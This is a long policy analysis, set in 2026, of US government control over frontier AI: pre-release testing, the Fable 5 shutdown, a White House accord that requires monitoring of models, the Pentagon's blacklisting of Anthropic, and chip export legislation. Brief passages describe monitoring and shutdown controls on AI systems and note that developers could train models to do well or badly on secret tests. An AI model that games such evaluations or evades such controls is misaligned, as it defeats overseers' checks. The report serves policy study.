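Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models for testing before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for a public account of the testing and left out other frontier developers. The order gives the NSA the leading role and NIST only a consultative one.

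Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that senior officials had fired CAISI's new director within days of hiring him. He wrote that its staff had also reportedly spent much of the period after Mythos under a stop-work order, forbidden even to talk to other agencies. That report, if right, is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony in July, when he pointed legislators to CAISI for such evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards at some point, so any stoppage cannot have been total or permanent.

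Anthropic's cooperation with the Commerce Department now goes beyond testing. In the letter that ended the June shutdown, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the two sides negotiated this privately and left no guidance for the next company. Anthropic may well have been willing to do all of this, but it agreed while the government was keeping its main product off the market, so it is hard to call the agreement fully voluntary.

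### Twelve days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it opened a limited preview to a small group of partners "at their request", where "their" refers to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

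OpenAI complied, but said in a statement quoted by the geopolitical analysts at Stratfor that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It thought compliance was the best route to wider access later. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. Stratfor writes that federal officials vetted them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Vetting implies that officials could reject a partner, but OpenAI may have shared the list only as a courtesy.

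None of this followed the procedure in the executive order; officials simply asked. The framework's deadline was still five weeks away, and the order gives officials no role in the move to general release.

The delay was a modest burden on OpenAI. It lasted 12 days, well under the 30 that the order contemplates for the government's own access, but OpenAI would have had no deadline to hold officials to if they had let it run for 12 weeks. Ball had predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. Officials instead said yes before they had finished the framework, though Ball was right that nobody knew the requirements. The public still has no account of what satisfied the government between 26 June and 8 July.

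### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has built a licensing system in all but name. He concedes that no single measure does this, but says that together the measures let the president decide the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public gets them. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy and supports much of it, makes a similar argument, calling the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

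No licensing rule forbids developers from releasing a model until a public authority permits it, so a developer may release one without telling the government. How voluntary the review is in practice depends on the consequences the developer expects if it does so. Kessler's remark in July about the "tools at our disposal" was a fairly plain warning, and OpenAI's stated reason for complying suggests that it expected wider access to depend on the government's goodwill.

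The Fable 5 case supports the argument less directly than Conner suggests, because the dispute began after a launch that the government had reportedly approved. The shutdown showed what can happen to a developer that refuses a request, but not to one that skips the review, which no frontier developer is publicly known to have done.

The case also shows that approval gives a developer little legal protection. A company with a real licence can usually demand reasons and a hearing before the authority revokes it, but Anthropic could demand neither. Developers therefore bear some of the burdens of a licensing system without the legal security of a licence.

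A reasonable test of whether the review is coercive is whether a company expects refusal to hurt it more than compliance, and whether officials can inflict that harm without having to justify it to a court or a legislature. OpenAI's position in June 2026 met both conditions. September is harder to judge because OpenAI itself had rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it had its own reasons to want government testers to look at the model. The pressure also varies among developers, since one whose customers are all verified Americans has much less to fear from an export order than one that sells worldwide.

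Fear only partly explains why companies take part, since they often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest. Just Security recommends asking how this order empowers both the industry and the White House. The largest developers got a chance to shape the framework, and the White House got a say over releases without having to go through Congress.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

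On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
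- An external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors. They make a general promise to remedy problems, but none of the four layers obliges them to delay a model that fails its checks. However, the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

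Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Congress passed no law to create it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents. Its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" is odd in tone for a voluntary arrangement.

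On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will serve as its contact point with Clayton's group and coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force will also develop guidance on how to evaluate compliance measures, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could indirectly give the accord some legal weight. If prosecutors come to treat the accord's four layers as the mark of a responsible company, a developer without them will be in a worse position when something goes wrong.

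The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the signatories. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The report mentions no penalty for missing a deadline and no plan to send the audits to Congress.

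### The case for doing it this way

The administration can argue that executive action is faster than legislation. Officials finished the framework within two months of the order, while Congress still had no consensus on a frontier AI law in December. A threshold set by statute might also be out of date before it took effect.

Voluntary review may also get more candid answers. The Congressional Research Service says companies that take part can expect probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The order includes a promise to protect confidential material and intellectual property, and engineers will probably say more to officials bound by that promise than to a regulator preparing a case against them. Still, a statute could include the same protections.

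Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests. A published list of the hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But this doesn't justify hiding everything. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that trigger export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same division for AI, with a public capability threshold and secret tests. The official who declined to publish even unclassified parts of the framework claimed more secrecy than national security requires.

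As for coercion, the Atlantic Council recounts that a senior White House official told Politico the June order came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The administration may sincerely prefer cooperation, but a company that hears this explanation will still reach the same conclusion as Conner.

Among the critics, De Mooy considers pre-release security review reasonable in principle, Ball calls the underlying worries legitimate, and Conner accepts that a president may sometimes have to act against a dangerous model. They object mainly that the president has set the terms alone and can keep them secret.

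### What Congress loses

If Congress had set up the review by statute, members could amend it. If an agency had set it up by regulation, the agency would normally have published a draft, taken comments and sent the final rule to Congress, which can block a rule with a joint resolution of disapproval. Such resolutions rarely succeed because they must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, but they do force a debate and a vote. Congress may never debate or vote on a framework that officials call voluntary and do not make public.

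Congress also had little chance to use its control of spending, because the order relies on money already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury's 2027 budget made no specific request for the vulnerability clearinghouse the order tells it to run, so appropriators had no request to attach conditions to. The courts are unlikely to provide a check either. A company that has agreed to a request has no binding demand to challenge, and it has good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model.

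Legislators would struggle to detect favouritism, because the selection criteria are unpublished and there is no duty to disclose reviews. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while turning down its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

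The arrangement is also easy to change. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Trump's successor could drop Executive Order 14409 just as quickly, or keep the framework and make it much stricter without publishing the changes. For this reason, the Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass legislation that would bind the next administration as well as this one.

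## What control does government buying give, and to whom?

Buying a model gives the executive a strong say over how the government uses it, and some influence over what the supplier sells to other customers. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. When the company refused, the Pentagon excluded it from defence work, and a federal appeals court has upheld the exclusion. Congress can attach rules to defence money and programmes. Its members drafted several such rules after the dispute, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026.

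### How a purchase turns into a rule

An agency can write conditions into a contract without new legislation, because the contract binds only the company that signs it. The agency can specify how the supplier tests the model, which uses the supplier must allow and who can switch the model off. Eligibility rules apply earlier and limit who may bid. An agency can also exclude a supplier, and sometimes forbid its other contractors from using that supplier's products.

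Exclusion puts the most pressure on private sales. A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, prohibits contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that this phrase is hard to apply. A contractor's accounting tool may run on Claude, or Claude may be built into software that the whole company uses, including staff on the defence contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products everywhere, and Anthropic would then lose business that the ban doesn't formally cover.

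### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July and became the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. In September 2025, during talks about the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials insisted on access for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

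The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. He said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

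The government has a democratic argument. Voters elected the president, not Amodei, so it is uncomfortable for a private executive to decide what the armed forces may do. But "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is its own policy, which it can rewrite. Where Congress has set no limit, the phrase leaves the decision largely to the department that wants to use the model.

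### From the president's post to the designation

On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump's directive covered the whole government. The military still used Claude in its attack on Iran that weekend and continued to use it afterwards, according to US media reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

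Amodei said in a public statement in late February that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of Anthropic's safeguards. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Claude being a security risk and the other on Claude being essential to security.

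An order under the Act would also have raised the hard legal question of whether the government can make a developer retrain a model to do things it currently refuses. Moving the government to the front of the queue for an existing product is a familiar use of the law, but requiring retraining is much closer to ordering a new product. The government chose exclusion instead, so no court had to decide. Congress has some leverage over this power because most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it.

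Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and that the matter was urgent. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon sent notices to the company on 4 March and made the designation public on 5 March. No American company had publicly received this designation before.

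Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for use against adversaries. Neil Chilson, a Republican former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought it looked like "massive overreach". Former defence and security officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, protested in a letter to lawmakers, but none of these critics could undo the designation.

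The designation was narrower than the announcement had suggested. Amodei said it applied only when Claude was used as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers agreed, according to TAG24's *Anthropic CEO vows to fight Pentagon's unprecedented supply chain risk designation*. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers and expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single provider.

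OpenAI quickly took over as a supplier, though Sam Altman later called his company's deal "sloppy" and said he was working to revise it. A developer's limits on military use therefore offer little protection if the Pentagon can buy a similar model without those limits from a rival.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws that give the danger similar names but define it differently. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

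In the section 3252 case, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set the designation aside. She reasoned that openly enforcing a contractual limit in good faith is not how an adversary subverts a system. She also found that the department had violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism.

A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The other designation was still in force anyway.

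On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under section 4713 two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the plain sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

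The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable alternative. Anthropic argued that he could have ended its contract without calling it a threat. The judges thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have carried the same stigma, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They allowed the department a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude. This part of the reasoning is less convincing than it looks, because ending one contract would not have stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

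On free speech, the court found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused the exclusion. The department had kept doing business with the company through years of such advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and would have required intentional subversion or deception. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. National Law Review gives examples that have nothing to do with AI safety and cover a large part of the software industry: a provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment, or one that can push updates to its software.

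Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That was the latest known step as of 4 December.

Congress could settle the main question faster than the courts by amending section 4713, enacted in 2018, to require hostile intent. But the president could veto the amendment, so for now a broad phrase in the law favours the executive, as broad phrases in export law did in June.

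### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, Trump turned the lesson he drew from the dispute into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

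Because of the word "capability", a promise not to switch the model off may not be enough if the supplier still could, which will push agencies towards copies that run on computers they control. The word also affects recalls, because if a developer finds a dangerous flaw and withdraws a model from the public, it may be unable to withdraw it from the military. The government gets a veto over the recall of its own copy, while other customers still depend on the developer.

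Agency heads must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The duty also covers subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as a duty to drop firms that repeatedly limit government use, and says observers largely see it as a response to the Anthropic case. The provision doesn't mention usage limits. It leaves officials to decide whether a refusal trained into a model counts as preventing use, and how many refusals make a pattern.

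Suppliers will probably adapt before the question is settled. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects broad "no military use" terms to become harder to maintain in practice. The memorandum doesn't cancel such terms, and a developer can keep them if it is willing to lose the sale. But the memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, which makes any one refusal less disruptive for the government.

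Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for an urgent operation. They must report each one within 30 days to the president's national security adviser and science adviser. The memorandum requires no report to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

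The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and the use of AI to censor speech, but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds no limit beyond existing law. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, the main rule on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. The executive was therefore revising the rule while Congress was still deciding whether to put it into a statute.

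### How Congress can attach conditions

Congress passes two kinds of defence bill each year. Appropriations acts provide the money. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorises programmes, but doesn't fund them. Congress can use either to require the Pentagon to do something, forbid it, or allow it only after the Pentagon meets a condition. For example, Congress can use an appropriations act to bar spending on a certain use of AI, and federal officials may not lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld.

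Conditions can affect officials personally. The Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027 would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

Congress can also stop a purchase by not funding it. Trump's defence request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, to be funded through a special budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). By early December that approach appeared to have failed. Congress could hold up one of the largest AI purchases the government has planned without passing a law on AI or overriding a veto.

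Temporary funding has a similar effect. The Pentagon has run on a stopgap law since the fiscal year began in October, and programmes due to start in fiscal 2027 generally can't begin under it. But this delays useful safety programmes as much as reckless ones, and gives Congress no say over how the Pentagon uses models it already has.

### The answers in the 2027 bills

Several senators wrote bills in response to the dispute or to the wartime use of AI that followed. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Gillibrand's bill would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, conducting domestic surveillance of Americans and operating most weapons that are fully autonomous, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the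 final say over autonomous weapons and require records of how the military selected its targets. In the House, a bipartisan bill from Don Beyer and Tom Barrett would put human oversight of AI weapons into federal law.

A bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons got furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted much of it into the committee's NDAA, which the committee finished drafting on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main provisions:

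- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must test systems under realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No AI system may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

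Directive 3000.09 already requires human judgment but has not clearly defined it. Putting the requirement into a statute would stop a defence secretary from deleting it, and the draft explains more of what it means in practice. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Its text would therefore regulate rather than prohibit one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to support. On the other use, domestic surveillance, the text is less specific than the rival Democratic bills.

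Enforcement is another weak point. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that none of the Senate bills it compares comprehensively defines meaningful human control. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations at that pace may comply with a rule on human judgment while exercising little judgment.

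The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by a narrow, largely party-line vote. The bill would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, and the committee version also included a framework for deploying new models faster. The House draft "failed to adopt policies to strengthen human oversight" of autonomous weapons, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours such rules.

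Exceptions could weaken any limits that survive. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says Congress should have to vote to allow any weapon that could kill civilians with little human involvement, instead of letting the president waive a ban and report the waiver. This would give legislators the decision. Congress could vote before the Pentagon fields a system, when time matters less, which would address the objection presidents would raise that a vote could take months during a war.

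A bipartisan Senate bill from October would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The other provisions mostly govern the Pentagon's own conduct. They would narrow what counts as lawful use but wouldn't determine whether a supplier may refuse a use that remains lawful.

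### A deadline of 3 January

The Senate never debated its NDAA because a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats voted against the motion, citing the Iran war and the bill's overall cost, which held up AI provisions that their own leaders on defence had written. Putting AI rules in a bill that covers the whole military gives them a good chance of passing, but disputes over other military issues can then delay them.

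Committee staff are negotiating a compromise that Congress could still pass in December, and lawmakers also want it to include limits on chip exports. If it doesn't become law by 3 January 2027, both bills expire, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The stopgap funding runs out earlier, on 11 December.

Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, so his AI provisions would probably return in the next bill. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair its House counterpart, has promised to examine contracts with private companies. Without waiting for either of them, the Pentagon published a memo on 3 December with milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, even though support for the command in the defence bill looked tenuous (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks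 Tenuous*).

### Models that the government doesn't buy

A purchase contract governs what a developer provides to the government. It normally leaves the developer free to train a stronger model, use it internally or sell it to the public, and a developer that doesn't want government business doesn't have to sign one.

Anthropic's experience shows the limit of control through government buying. The Pentagon excluded the company in March, but it still announced Mythos Preview in April and launched Fable 5 in June. When the administration wanted Fable 5 off the market, the Pentagon had already imposed its heaviest procurement penalty, and the government turned to export law instead.

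Excluding a company from military contracts because officials consider it too risky can even reduce oversight of it. The October Senate bill would require large Pentagon AI contractors to report to the Pentagon, so it would presumably not cover Anthropic's models while the Pentagon refuses to buy them.

Government buying puts the most pressure on firms that depend on defence contracts, and less on a developer with many private customers. The pressure is weakest for open-weight models. The government can forbid its contractors to use such a model in government work, but it has no contract with most people who run a copy.

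Congress faces the same limit when it acts through defence spending. It can forbid the Pentagon to use a model or refuse to pay for one, but the developer can still release that model to everyone else.

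## Can a legislature control chip exports and computing power?

Congress can control chip exports because the Constitution lets it regulate foreign commerce, and the president's power over exports comes from laws that Congress passed. It has left decisions about these exports to the Commerce Department, which approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Congress may soon limit that discretion. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, and one of them would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has made data centres easier to build inside the United States, rather than restricting them.

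### Why chips are a point of control

Developers need advanced chips to train a model and more of them to run it for users. Few companies can supply them. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan does much of the manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms dominate the market for the machines that chip factories need. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's shortage of chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI.

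Export law fits chips better than chatbots. A chip has to cross a border, so nobody disputes that selling one to a buyer in Shanghai is an export. But smugglers can still bring chips into China despite the controls, and a Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any chips.

Chip controls affect releases only indirectly. They influence who can train a frontier model and how many users a developer can serve, but they don't stop a developer that already has its chips from releasing a model.

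### The H200 decision

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies for a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. BIS writes its own policy for reviewing applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it starts from refusal, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application. It can switch between the two without asking Congress.

The administration has changed course several times. In April 2025 it announced a ban on sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits, but dropped the ban a few months later. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to China and to let AMD sell its MI325X there. BIS moved both chips to case-by-case review in January 2026. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their customers screen users to keep the Chinese military from using the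 chips. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half its US sales, and the US government takes a 25% cut.

David Sacks, then the AI czar, argued that America keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China has a reason to build its own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that nobody can enforce the safeguards. According to Khawam, even under the cap, China could buy nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

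Sacks's argument depends on whether access to American chips would make China try less hard to replace them. Early evidence suggests it would not. Beijing told its technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and a leading official of China's chip industry association said imports would not weaken the country's determination to innovate independently.

### What the licensing records showed

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of these licences. Such records are normally confidential, but Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release them. This 2018 law was also the basis for the June order against Anthropic. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, roughly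 a quarter.

BIS treated the buyers differently. Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent was approved for all 150,000 it requested, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. Baidu and the carmaker BYD also had their full requests approved. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in June 2026, after the approvals, though they had appeared briefly on a version it withdrew in February.

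McGuire doubts that Commerce carried out "any serious national security review", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. The records are not enough to determine who is right, but Tencent's licence is the hardest to explain.

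Approved chips are not always delivered. Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped as of May. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October, before stopping all such shipments, including licensed ones.

Mast's release informed the public about decisions that were already at least six months old. His bill would have told Congress beforehand.

### A bill modelled on arms sales

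Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 as the administration moved to license the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Under the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a sale to China or another "country of concern" would go through these steps:

1. The seller applies for a licence for that sale. BIS may not issue a general licence that covers everyone.
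2. At least 30 days before approving it, BIS sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions.
3. Congress can prohibit the sale by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days.
4. If Congress doesn't, BIS may issue the licence.

The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports.

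BIS would have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support its country's military or intelligence services. This requirement might restrain officials more than the threat of a vote. For example, to license chips for Tencent, the Commerce Department would have had to contradict the Pentagon in writing.

The process comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which since 1976 has required the executive to notify Congress before major arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports Mast's bill, presents this history as its main precedent. But members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, and none has stopped a sale.

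Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that Congress gets most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, which is called a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates, though no law requires it to. In February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

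The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. In the days before, about a dozen conservative influencers had attacked it in very similar posts. Nobody has established who organised the posts, and Nvidia, which opposed the bill, has not confirmed any connection. Sacks replied "Correct" to a post that described the bill as an assault on presidential authority.

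### The arithmetic of disapproval

Congress once had an easier way to stop executive decisions, because many older laws let a single chamber cancel one by a vote. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, and the House of Representatives voted to reverse their decision. The Court held that the House could not change a person's legal rights on its own. Such a measure has to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto.

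The same reasoning ruled out a veto by both chambers without the president, which was how Congress could block arms sales at the time. Congress switched to joint resolutions for these sales in 1986.

If BIS gives notice of a chip sale that the president wants, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a resolution against it, assuming every member votes. Mast's bill uses the arms-sales law's Senate procedure, which limits debate, so opponents of the resolution could not filibuster it. In the House, however, the resolution gets priority only after a committee sends it to the floor, and a committee that opposes it can refuse to do so.

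From January, Democrats could pass the measure alone. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

The 42 to 2 vote suggests that those Republicans might exist. But the committee members were voting on a general rule and did not have to defy a veto. A closer comparison is 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to sell weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates without waiting for congressional review. Both chambers passed three resolutions of disapproval, and he vetoed all of them. The Senate's override votes on 29 July were 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41, each 11 or 12 votes short of two-thirds of those voting, so the House never had to vote on an override. Democrats will have nine more senators in January than they had then, which would narrow the gap but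 not close it.

Congress would also have little time. Mast's text requires it to *enact* the resolution within 30 days, and the Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he uses all ten, both chambers have about 18 days to pass the resolution, minus the time they need to override a veto. If Congress misses the deadline, BIS can issue the licence on schedule. Congress might have to repeat this process for each buyer, and the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them.

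So the power to disapprove would rarely stop a determined president. Requiring notice could still help, because a president who had to defend each sale in public before the chips shipped might propose fewer sales.

### Banning the sale instead

The version that the committee approved in January also took some decisions away from the executive. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to a country of concern, and the president could not waive the ban. To stop Nvidia from designing another H20, the ban also covered chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeded a lower performance threshold. The H200 stayed under the notice procedure.

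Under the notice procedure, a sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a law against it, whereas a ban blocks every sale until Congress passes a law to allow it. The president can veto a law that blocks a sale, but he can't use his veto to lift a ban. Either chamber can keep a ban in place by declining to repeal it, which gives each of them roughly the blocking power over these chips that *Chadha* took away.

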